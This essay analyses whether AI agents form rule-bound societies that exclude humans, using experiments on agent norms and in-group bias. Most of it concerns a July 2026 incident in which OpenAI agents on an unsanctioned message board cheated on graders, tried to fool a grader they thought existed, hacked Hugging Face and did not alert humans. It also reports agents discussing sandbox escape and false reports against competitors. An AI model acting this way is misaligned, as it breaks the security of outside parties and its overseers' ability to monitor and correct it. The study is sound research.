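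Agents may also misuse rules to harm competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), agents could report rule-breakers, and a single report was enough to remove the accused. In one set of trials, half the agents were given extra training on bad advice or insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. When the agents competed to market products on a simulated social media site, the badly trained ones filed many false reports against competitors, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In a shared fishery, however, agents with the same training reported mostly real offenders, probably because overfishing by others threatened their own catch. They seem to have enforced the rules when doing so benefited them. Ye and Steinhardt reduced the abuse with a system that tracked how reliable each agent's reports were and punished repeated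 false reports more heavily.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents that shared a fishery propose their own laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. When fish were plentiful, no one starved during the twelve rounds in 75% of runs with laws, compared with 52.5% of runs without them. After Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. When the fishery could not feed all five agents, laws hardly helped. Agents often proposed exiling a particular member but almost never passed the proposal. In a separate test of a single exile law, 8% of votes were in favour when the ballot named the victim and 55% when the removal would come later.

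Rehm's agents clearly made rules together, but it is doubtful that they felt bound by them. One model supported its own exile bills 85% of the time when they would remove someone else and 3% when they would remove the model's own agent. An actor can dislike a rule and still accept that it applies, but these votes give no sign of that. The agents also did not have to decide whether to carry out a law after it passed, because the software carried it out.

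*Restitution Over Deterrence* compares formal enforcement with persuasion. One greedy agent emptied a shared fishery within two or three rounds, and social pressure mostly failed to stop it. Letting the agents return the greedy agent's catch by majority vote worked much better. However, two recent Claude models partly restrained the greedy agent just by talking to it. This is closer to how a binding rule works, because an appeal to a rule had some effect without a penalty.

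Perhaps the clearest case of agents treating a breach as a wrong comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies work together. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game in which some agents secretly had to sabotage the group's work and the others tried to catch them. The group voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical fault. The next day a human administrator, who was in a much better position to know, explained that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". They had considered an excuse and rejected it, as people do when they think someone has broken a rule. But humans had designed the game around accusations, so the agents might not have behaved this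 way otherwise.

### What agents inherit from human writing

Models have already gone some way along the first of Buzan's two routes to a society, shared culture. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment in which models often abandoned a correct answer after reading that several other participants had given the same wrong one. The other participants were only lines of text and could not reward or punish anybody. The models had apparently picked up the habit of conforming from the writing of people who had to worry about what others thought. In another experiment they discuss, most of the models gave in to the majority more often when their vote was public or when they expected to keep working with the others.

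Agents may therefore start out with some sensitivity to disapproval, which helps make rules binding among humans. They also learn what a promise or a theft is from examples that nearly always involve humans. If agents based their society's rules on those examples, the rules would probably cover humans from the start, and agents would need a reason to leave them out.

But interaction can change the preferences agents start with. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran the naming game with pairs of ordinary words. When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents from four models had nearly identical preferences, yet groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT or Llama agents on "his". The outcome also became more predictable as groups grew. Above a certain size, groups of a given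 model that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Agents could therefore drift from the human culture they began with, and tests on individual agents might not reveal the direction of that drift.

A shared culture also doesn't guarantee membership. Women in classical Athens shared a language and gods with the men, but needed a male guardian to represent them in court. Agents could likewise understand human ideas of fairness and still not let humans bring complaints.

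### Rules for contact at machine speed

Humans have a smaller role when agents come to share rules out of practical need. Anagnou and Salge describe how trading firms raced to cut a signal's round-trip time between Chicago and New York. A dedicated cable reduced it from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then brought it down to 8.5. Nobody can consult a person in that time. Agents dealing with one another at such speeds may need rules about who goes first or what counts as an agreement, and only other agents could invoke those rules quickly enough to matter. The holds and vetoes that agents used in the July 2026 incident are an early example of agents' rules for managing work among themselves.

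Rules of this kind could affect people without involving them. The pricing algorithms kept prices high by monitoring and punishing one another, and in a real market customers would have paid more as a result. This required no hostility toward customers and little attention to them, because it depended only on what the other sellers did.

People can still change the conditions under which such rules develop. The trading race happens because exchanges process orders continuously, so the fastest firm wins. Economists have proposed that exchanges process orders in frequent batches instead, which would end the race. Humans have a good deal of influence here because they control the exchange, not because they have any claim under the rules that traders or agents follow among themselves. If agents ran the exchange too, humans would need some other way to make their interests count.

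## Rules and roles among 1,200 AI agents in July 2026

In most experiments on agents' rules, researchers had designed the game, vote or penalty beforehand. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents developed rules on a message board that nobody had planned. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises, and wanted each agent to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible. One stuck agent left a request for help where others could see it, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, five days later, the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

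*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents dealt with one another. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

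These agents were not independent powers. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and early on 12 July a large share of those on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside had shut them down. But they affected one another, unlike most agents on Moltbook. Of 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, over 90% soon joined it. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Bull's remaining tests are harder to apply.

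### A common interest, and what agents gave up for it

The agents were trying to get passing scores, and within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any exercise without solving it. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they got the answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the mistaken belief gave agents with quite different exercises the same problem of getting a cheat past the grader. Bull requires only that the members of a society be aware of common interests, and states have often allied against threats that turned out not to exist.

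The agents seem to have been aware of this interest. In their reasoning they wrote about "peers" and "the collective", and they organised projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. Most also had reasons of their own to take part. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted to learn about the grader and only 21 wrote about helping peers or the collective.

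Some agents went further and risked their own exercises to help the rest. In one kind of experiment, agents could learn about the grader only if a volunteer submitted its answer. Submitting ended the volunteer's run, so only the others could use the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agent accepted a dangerous test, promised to report back and was never heard from again, and the others warned against repeating the test.

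It is less clear how much the volunteers thought they were giving up. An agent that had already seen the answer by cheating considered itself "poisoned", because it expected the grader to fail it whatever it did next. Volunteering takes little altruism from an agent that thinks it has nothing to lose. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after other agents pressed it, reasoning that "our own utility maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed the experiments prepared to run one itself, then withdrew because it decided the risk to its own score was too high. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says the altruism was "not absolute", since agents would accept a loss for a big benefit to the others but not for a small one.

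Even so, agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own exercises, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any of them free-riding. The agents also, at least sometimes, asked for consent before a sacrifice. One authorised a test only if the volunteer would "accept permadeath", meaning the permanent loss of any chance to complete its exercise. This is a small sign of the first of Bull's elementary goals, some security against harm from other members, although the agents asking could also apply considerable pressure.

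### Holds, vetoes and promises

Agents that shared files and computers could easily ruin each other's work, and they soon had names for ways to prevent this. An agent could post a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone, or a "veto" to stop a plan another agent had announced. Some files and machines had an "owner", which decided who could use them and when.

One team had a file that only its owner, agent B, was supposed to replace. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but was reluctant to use it, and asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It then remembered that agent C had waited in a similar emergency and then gone ahead, and decided to do the same. D announced a countdown, nobody vetoed the plan, and D restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on replacing the file itself.

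D treated the rule as a reason against acting, looked for an accepted exception and gave the others a chance to object, which is more than predicting what they would do. The agents had something like stable possession, one of Bull's elementary goals, though no software enforced it. The rule also had a practical purpose, since two agents writing to the same place could spoil the file, but most property rules among people have practical purposes too.

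Another agent kept respecting a hold after noticing that many others were breaking it. Convention is a poor explanation for this, since the agent knew that others were not following the hold. The agent may have regarded the hold as binding, or it may have been obeying an instruction, as it had been trained to do, regardless of who issued it. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents may have interpreted requests on the board as instructions, and one researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

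Agents also appealed to promises. An agent called KAM1196A had agreed to a test that would probably make it fail its exercise, then asked to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it to "please honor commit", adding that KAM1196A was poisoned anyway and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, "yet continuity and fairness says go", and concluded, "We'll honor." Besides the promise, it weighed the benefit to the others against its own poor prospects. The investigators are not certain that it went through with the test.

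Agents broke the rules many times. One announced a risky plan and invited vetoes but allowed only about forty seconds for them, which followed the rule in form but made it useless. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold, suspected an agent that was "reckless or malign" (in the investigators' paraphrase), and decided to restore the work and post a veto. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint about agents that were blocking a shared queue: "They ignored our pause requests." It also describes a case in which agents respected a hold and waited for permission to continue.

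Complaints like these suggest that agents saw some breaches as wrongs. Several agents also apologised to the board for the confusion after accidentally setting off false alarms during their experiments, much as a state might explain itself after its patrol strayed across a border. However, Wijk and colleagues describe no case in which agents fined or expelled a rule-breaker, and they give no figure for how often agents obeyed. They write that the holds and vetoes varied in effectiveness, while Cotra told Dwarkesh Podcast that agents mostly obeyed them. The agents treated some rules as binding, but it is uncertain how many agents did so or how consistently.

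### Mailboxes, coordinators and signed messages

Institutions in Bull's sense are practices that uphold the rules, so a message board alone would not count. The mailboxes on it show how a practice could spread. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox for itself and told the others, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, found the main list too crowded and created an inbox. It invited its peers to write there, and they did. Some hours later another agent inspected such an inbox and copied the idea. The investigators counted 19,504 mailbox messages.

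Mailboxes made communication easier, but coordinators came closer to settling who could tell whom what to do. The most active coordinator arrived about ten hours after the board began, with the same exercise as the agent that founded the board and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and many of the agents it chose passed parts of the work on to others. Other agents took over as coordinators during the attack. Bull counted the special role of the great powers among the institutions of the society of states. The coordinators' role was similar in that agents with more resources took on more responsibility for managing common affairs, and others largely accepted this. Nobody elected the coordinators, and their authority seems to have rested on being useful.

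The signed messages are perhaps the best example of an institution that upheld rules. Anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unintended action. Agents then began to sign important messages with a code that only the holder of a secret key could produce but others could check. One coordinator required a signature for future permissions to go ahead. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and the group had sent 429 signed messages.

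James argued that regular dealings between states already require rules about who may speak for whom. The agents managed for days without reliable rules of this kind, and developed them when the lack caused trouble. This fits Buzan's practical route to a society quite well. But under 1% of the board's text messages were signed, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

The practice outlived some of its founders. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and sent many more signed messages, though they did not study this period. Bull's examples of institutions lasted for centuries, and five days is too short to call anything settled. Even in that time, though, agents with no memory of the board's beginning could learn its practices from what others had left there.

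### Protection that humans could not claim

Few of these rules concerned people. The investigators had an AI model search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six real cases, and none of those agents alerted anyone. One thought that reporting was not part of its task. Another asked whether it could notify anyone and answered, "No user." Cotra pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents had internet access by then and could have sent an email.

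Some agents reported problems to the board instead. One found an exposed secret key and called on the other agents to contain the danger urgently. It seems to have recognised that something had gone wrong and that an authority should know, but it treated the other agents as that authority.

The agents sometimes held back for the sake of people outside the group. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought that would be unethical, but it kept using its access to them. An agent also considered sending a "polite one email" to a researcher who controlled a private dataset, asking for access. It wondered whether this would be appropriate and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access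 or information. The first agent accepted the veto, writing "Clear VETO, do not email."

So the agents had a rule that protected a human, and it worked. But the agent that cast the veto had also helped to open the way for the attack, which makes it hard to read the decision as general concern for human interests. More importantly, only agents could invoke the rule. The researcher did not know that the agents were discussing an email, could not have vetoed it, and could not have complained to the board if an agent had sent it anyway.

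Laws against cruelty protect a horse in much the same way. If its owner beats it, the horse depends on some person to notice and bring a case. A tenant with a lease, by contrast, can go to court herself when the landlord changes the locks. She can also waive the protection, for example by agreeing to move out early. The researcher could not waive the protection either. Perhaps the researcher would have been happy to grant access, or would at least have wanted to know that someone was after the data, but the veto that prevented the manipulation also prevented the researcher from deciding.

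A person who can invoke a rule also has some protection when the members' interests change. The agent that wanted to send the email asked permission, and one other agent happened to object. If that agent had been busy, or had thought the dataset was worth an awkward email, the agents' practices would have given the researcher no other protection.

The agents' treatment of ownership shows the same gap. D worried about replacing a file that belonged to B. Agents also knew that Hugging Face's systems belonged to someone else and that using them was outside their task, but one said its task was impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." When Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the board that its access no longer worked. Neither seems to have recognized the closure as an owner's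 objection.

However, no human tried to use the agents' rules, so we do not know how the agents would have responded. The people in charge of OpenAI's security response had not understood that the board existed. Before the agents began signing messages, a person who could reach the board might have posted a hold and had it obeyed, if only because the agents assumed another agent had posted it. Even the signatures did not exclude people in principle, since anyone could have posted a key. Humans were outside the agents' arrangements, but the evidence doesn't show that the agents had a rule to keep them out.

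### A society, an exchange of favours or copies acting alike

An essay from Dwarkesh Podcast calls the successive message boards at OpenAI civilisations. Newport, a computer scientist, objects to this description in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* He points out that language models sometimes produce plausible but made-up reasons for what they do, and that they were trained on many stories about rebellious machines. He first described the swarm as a standard arrangement in which a program delegates parts of its work to helpers, but corrected this on 1 September after learning that hundreds of agents had been running separately.

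Newport's warning about reasoning applies to much of the most striking evidence. An agent that writes about fairness before a sacrifice may not be acting out of fairness. Rao argues similarly in *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* that excited language does not prove that an agent felt excitement, though he notes that the agents built an organisational vocabulary. The objection is weaker against the agents' actions. D waited before restoring the file, and the agent that had asked about the email accepted the veto. Cotra said that the investigators had at first wondered whether the talk of holds and vetoes was "weird play-acting". They changed their minds once they could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them and follow projects from beginning to end.

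*When models identify as a swarm* suggests that agents may have come to think of themselves as members of a swarm, and that this identity spread through the board and shaped what they did. A reader replied that each agent may simply have helped others in the hope of getting help back. In one case that supports this, an agent offered to watch another's process if the other did the same in return, and the other agreed. But Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades, and an agent whose run was about to end could not expect a favour later. Reciprocity therefore explains the sharing of information better than it explains the sacrifices. It also doesn't count against calling the agents a society, because Bull never required states to be altruistic. Many of their rules last because each state expects to benefit from them.

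The agents may have been near-copies of one model acting alike, which is the hardest reading to dismiss. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of the same research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and believes that they generalised from this to communicating without permission. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" by the collaboration, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), because the industry is already encouraging agents to work together. On the near-copies reading, the agents readily helped one another because each was disposed to do what the others would have done in its place. This would also explain why so many joined the attack and so few thought of telling anyone.

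The agents were near-copies of one another, which probably accounts for much of their willingness to cooperate and makes the group look closer to a single actor than 1,200 separate names would suggest. The rules still served a purpose, because even identical agents can overwrite the same file and need some way to decide which goes first. The agents also behaved differently when their positions differed. Those with a good chance of passing had more to lose from an experiment, and one that had made a promise tried to delay keeping it. It remains doubtful whether rules that worked among near-copies would work among agents from different companies, with different training and less reason to expect goodwill.

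The investigation could not settle this. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and nearly all their evidence came from 7 to 13 July. Nobody could test the main model in a different group because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove confidential material and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many examples are paraphrases.

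The reliance on AI is a more serious problem. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search them and select episodes for checking. This model had taken part in the incident, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was, or missed agents that thought about warning humans. The investigators saw no sign that it was deliberately misleading them, but say they might not have noticed if it were. The stories about D's file and the email are therefore better evidence that such conduct occurred than of how common it was.

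OpenAI's agents gathered without permission at least one other time. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents using 3,700 names posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks. They shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. Six weeks of messages might show whether agents keep their practices for more than a few days and whether newcomers adopt them.

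The board does not show how agents behave when their interests conflict, and a longer record of the same kind would not either. In July, one agent's passing did not prevent another from passing, so most quarrels were about shared facilities, and respecting a hold usually meant a delay. A better test would give agents from several developers a prize that only some of them could win. An agent that respected another's hold would then risk losing the prize, and the others would have to decide whether to punish an agent that ignored a hold.

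## Whether AI agents treat humans as an outside group

The agents in the July 2026 incident helped one another and gave people little thought. This doesn't show that they preferred their own kind, because no human was on the message board asking for help. To find out whether agents favour AI systems over people, researchers have to make them choose between the two. Several have done so, using points, advertisements and pieces of writing, and the results depend heavily on what the agents know about who they are dealing with.

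### How little it takes to form a group

Many of these experiments are based on one that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran with schoolboys around 1970. The boys looked at paintings, and the experimenters told each boy whether he preferred Klee or Kandinsky, though they had sorted the boys at random. Each boy then divided points between two other boys, knowing only which group each belonged to. Most boys gave more to their own group, and some accepted fewer points for their group to widen its lead over the other. Psychologists call this a minimal-group experiment because the groups have no history or quarrel and are little more than names.

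Language models learn from the writing of people, who tend to favour their own groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models sentences to complete, with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, wrote favourably about "us" and disparaged "them". Only some of the assistants did so. But "we" in human writing nearly always means a group of people, so we can't tell from this bias alone whether an AI agent will side with other AI systems, with humans or with neither.

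### Dividing points between pupils

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated the minimal-group experiment with 64 GPT-4o mini agents playing pupils at the same school. In one version, the researchers split the agents at random into two groups. An agent then chose one of 13 columns in a table, each giving a number of points to one pupil and a number to another. The two pupils were both from the agent's group, both from the other group, or one from each.

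The researchers used three families of table, which differed in how much the other pupil lost when an agent favoured its own side. In the simplest, each point gained by one pupil costs the other a point. An agent that picks column c, for any column from 1 to 12, gives

to the pupil in its own group: 19 − c

to the pupil in the other group: 5 + c

Column 7 gives both pupils 12 points, while column 4 gives 15 to the agent's own side and 9 to the other. When the pupils came from different groups, the average choice was 4.17, which gives the agent's own side nearly 6 points more. When both pupils came from the same group, the averages were 6.84 and 6.88, close to an even split.

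In another table, favouring one pupil takes more points from the other than it gives to the first. For example, column 7 gives both pupils nothing, while column 4 gives one pupil 6 points and takes 9 from the other. The average choice was 4.67, so agents were willing to leave the two pupils worse off in total to put their own side ahead.

The agents leaned furthest, to an average of 2.84, in the table where favouritism harms the other pupil least. That result is harder to interpret, because an agent might choose column 1 only for its higher total: the even split takes 2 points from each pupil, while column 1 gives one pupil 19 and takes 14 from the other. But one agent took the even split whenever both pupils came from the same group, and switched to column 1 for a mixed pair because "I want to support my own group member the most".

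In the other version of the experiment, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. The favouritism disappeared, and agents did not treat mixed pairs significantly differently from pairs within a group in any of the tables. In the simplest table, the average choice for mixed pairs was 6.72, a lead of about half a point. The favouritism came back when the researchers led agents to doubt that the humans were real.

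Wang and colleagues conclude that agents tend to favour their own side but have also learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which they apply only when they believe a human is there. The results of Hu and colleagues fit this, since assistant training seems to restrain the earlier tendency to favour their own side in some models. However, the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment had profiles with ages, hobbies and personalities, so they may just have been imitating children who stick up for their classmates. It isn't clear that an agent playing a twelve-year-old is treating AI systems as "us". The agents also did not put humans at a disadvantage unless the researchers made them doubt that a human was there.

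### When giving costs something

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) suspected that the effect of a group's name is exaggerated when agents divide points between others, because they give up nothing themselves. Chen tested 18 models, most of them newer than GPT-4o mini, in small societies of agents with arbitrary labels such as Blue and Gold. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Among the twelve OpenAI models that reacted strongly to a label alone, the typical gap between the two recipients was about 6 points. The gap fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves.

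Agents were influenced more by what they had seen others do. After ten rounds of play, favouritism rose by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and it extended to strangers with the same label. Chen then gave agents invented histories. Agents that read that everyone had shared evenly also shared almost evenly, and agents that read that their own group had favoured the other group did so too.

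GPT-6 Astra at first split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it had started every game that way, so it saw only fair behaviour. After reading a history in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but barely copied favouritism towards its own.

All of Chen's groups consisted of agents, and in some of the smaller models a change of wording removed the effect of history. But if the pattern also holds between AI systems and humans, agents would treat humans largely as they had seen other agents treat them. An agent that joined a project where the others ignored people's complaints would probably learn to ignore them too. A generous human might still be treated well, because 11 of the 15 OpenAI models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group.

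How fairly models treat people may also depend on how people are described in their training data. *Social Priors* (2026) compares versions of OLMo, an open model, after training on favourable or unfavourable descriptions of AI users. In a game where a player can send up to $10 to a partner, who may return some of it, the model sent an unfamiliar person an average of $3.40 after the favourable training and $1.10 after the unfavourable. The version trained on unfavourable descriptions also sent more to a device ($3.50) than to a person with the same record of exploiting partners ($1.50).

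### A taste for AI-written text

Agents may also unknowingly favour AI systems. For *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write their own versions. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend. They saw each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Thirteen research assistants did a similar task without knowing which descriptions humans had written.

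| Writer of the AI version | Item | AI version chosen by models | AI version chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues count the models' preference for AI text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's. If the models preferred AI text only because it was clearer, people should have preferred it just as much. For products, the difference between models and people is very large, but only six people judged each type of item, and the researchers call their human baseline preliminary.

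Nobody told the models which texts were AI-written, so they may have been responding to style rather than the author's identity. Yu and colleagues raised this issue in a published letter. In their *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues accept that models may be reacting to "stylistic regularities", but point out that a seller who writes her own advertisement loses the sale either way. That is true, and it makes the finding important for commerce. But the finding is weaker evidence about whether humans would be members, because a person who has an AI system write her advertisement gets the same advantage as an AI seller.

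The preference also doesn't seem to be specifically for a model's own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recomputed the results from 21,828 of the original choices, confirmed the main finding, and compared how often each model chose its own text with how often it chose text by the other four. For products, the averages were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three types of item, the difference was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public. They cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

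Hiring may be different. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examined whether models favour writing that resembles their own. A model that screens applicants may prefer résumés written by the same model to those written by humans or competing models, according to *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, an announcement from TRAILS, the research institute where Xu works. On that evidence, an AI system from another company could be as much an outsider to the screening model as a person is.

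### When agents know who the author is

Labels can reverse whether AI models prefer human or AI writing. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in 99 ways. They paired 30 of the retellings with versions by GPT-4, and asked 13 AI models and 556 people which of each pair better matched the intended style. Without labels, the models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time. With correct labels, the figure fell to 29.8%, and with swapped labels it rose to 64.1%. People also favoured text labelled as human-written, but less strongly.

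One of the exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose that version 28.9% of the time when told an AI had written it and 63.9% when told a human had. Some wrongly praised it for leaving out the letter.

The even split without labels suggests that the taste for AI prose is not general and may be strongest in advertising. The labels had an effect similar to what Wang and colleagues found, with models treating humans better when humans appeared to be involved, but the causes may be quite different. Haverals and Martin suspect that the models absorbed a common human prejudice against machine-made art. Admiring a group's work also does not make that group a member of one's society. European courts prized Chinese porcelain for centuries without treating China as a member of their society of states.

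### Favouritism and membership

An agent that favours other agents could still belong to a society with human members, just as a shopkeeper may prefer to hire people from her own village and still accept that any employee can sue her for unpaid wages. But fair treatment doesn't make humans members, just as the veto that protected a researcher in July 2026 gave the researcher no claim. In the experiments above, the recipients couldn't object to a division of points, and an agent's fairness to humans may have been only a habit of courtesy from its training.

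Another of Chen's experiments comes closer to testing membership. Two members of a group mistreated an agent for five rounds while the rest went along with it, and the victim stopped identifying with the group. An apology or the return of the stolen points helped somewhat, but on nearly all the models a public reprimand from the rest of the group helped most. The victim seems to have cared whether the group would treat the mistreatment as wrong. Researchers could run the same experiment with a human victim and see whether other agents reprimand the offenders without being told to. If agents did this only when the victim was another agent, that would be much better evidence that they treat humans as outsiders than a few points' difference in an allocation.

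Even then, researchers would have to rule out simpler reasons for agents to side with each other, such as shared goals or the hope of help in return. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) suggest changing who the partner is while keeping the partner's usefulness the same. If the agent's behaviour changes, usefulness can't be the whole explanation. They also found that current models' behaviour can change dramatically depending on how a task is framed, so a result from one setting may not predict much about another.

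People also treat artificial partners differently from human ones. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a 2026 review, describes a "machine penalty" in which people often cooperate less with a partner when they know it is artificial. It also reports that revealing a bot's identity can undo the cooperation the bot had achieved. In Buzan's account, a society forms through mutual recognition, which humans and AI agents do not currently give each other reliably.

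If a society of agents did form, it could easily use the division between AI systems and humans, since models already respond to it both as a label and as a difference in style. But it would be hard to tell who belonged on which side, because a person who writes through an AI assistant may look like an agent, and an agent can say that it is human. States had a similar problem with neutral merchant ships in wartime. A naval captain who doubted a ship's flag could stop it and inspect its papers, but he was supposed to bring any capture before a prize court, where the owners could contest it. Wang and colleagues' agents had no such procedure, and doubt alone made them start favouring their own side again.

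## Why AI systems might bind themselves to one another and leave humans out

AI systems could leave humans out of their rules without favouring their own kind. The core of this argument is much older than AI. Two neighbours of similar strength each have reason not to raid the other's fields, because the other could retaliate and because they would lose out if people heard about it. If humans became too weak to give AIs either reason for restraint, the AIs might keep strict property rules among themselves and still take what they wanted from people.

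### Why strength matters to justice

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that people have rules of property only because the rules are useful. People would have no use for them if anyone who lost an apple could reach for another just as good, or if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. In a shipwreck or a famine, self-preservation overrides the rules. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce and people favor themselves, but they can learn that they do better by leaving one another's things alone.

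Hume then imagined a species of rational creatures living among people, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity but would not be bound by justice towards them, and that the creatures would keep their possessions only by people's permission. However much people dealt with the creatures, they would remain outsiders, because such dealings "could not be called society, which supposes a degree of equality".

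These creatures can reason, so they could presumably understand and keep a promise, but they have no way to make anyone regret breaking a promise to them. That makes them a better analogy than animals for humans living among much more capable AIs.

Zagorac calls the passage controversial in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*. It is hard to accept as a moral view, since a baby's inability to retaliate doesn't entitle anyone to its inheritance. But the argument about AI depends only on Hume being right about how strong parties tend to behave, not about how they ought to behave.

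In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart explained in more detail why equality matters. Nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else for long without help, because even the strongest must sleep, so each person gains from a system in which everyone holds back. If a few people were immensely stronger and hardly needed rest, they might gain a lot from aggression and little from restraint. Rough equality also makes punishment possible, because those who keep the rules can usually overpower those who break them. Without rough equality, Hart thought, the weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection". The strong might fight one another at times, and accept rules on matters they were unwilling to fight over.

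H.L.A. Hart argued that people need to restrain themselves towards each other because they are roughly equal in strength, and even the strongest must sleep. AIs of similar strength would have the same reason for restraint. An AI doesn't sleep, but it depends on data centres and power stations that another AI could attack.

Hart also pointed out that a society can last without protecting everyone in it. Slave owners could carefully respect one another's claims while regarding the killing of a slave as a waste of resources or an offence against the slave's master. Hart thought a ruling group could hold down even a larger one if it was well organised and the larger group was not. So a society can clearly exclude reasoning beings who live in its midst, but it is harder to say whether AIs would have good reason to exclude humans.

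### Property rules that assign nothing to humans

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to AIs far more capable than people. Two such AIs might agree to leave each other's things alone unless they first negotiate a trade. They would have to settle what belongs to each of them, but they could do that without declaring that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans, if humans could put up little fight for them.

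Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that took human property would mostly not need to worry that other AIs would regard it as a thief and refuse to work with it. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he was a thief, because he hasn't broken his rule against stealing from people.

Thieves can be reliable among themselves even when their victims, unlike hens, understand ownership. Hume remarked in *Of Political Society* that robbers and pirates could not stay together without rules of fair division, the same rules they had broken with everyone else. But those rules didn't make robbery safe when the victims had powerful allies. The merchants whom pirates robbed had governments with navies, and those governments hanged many pirates.

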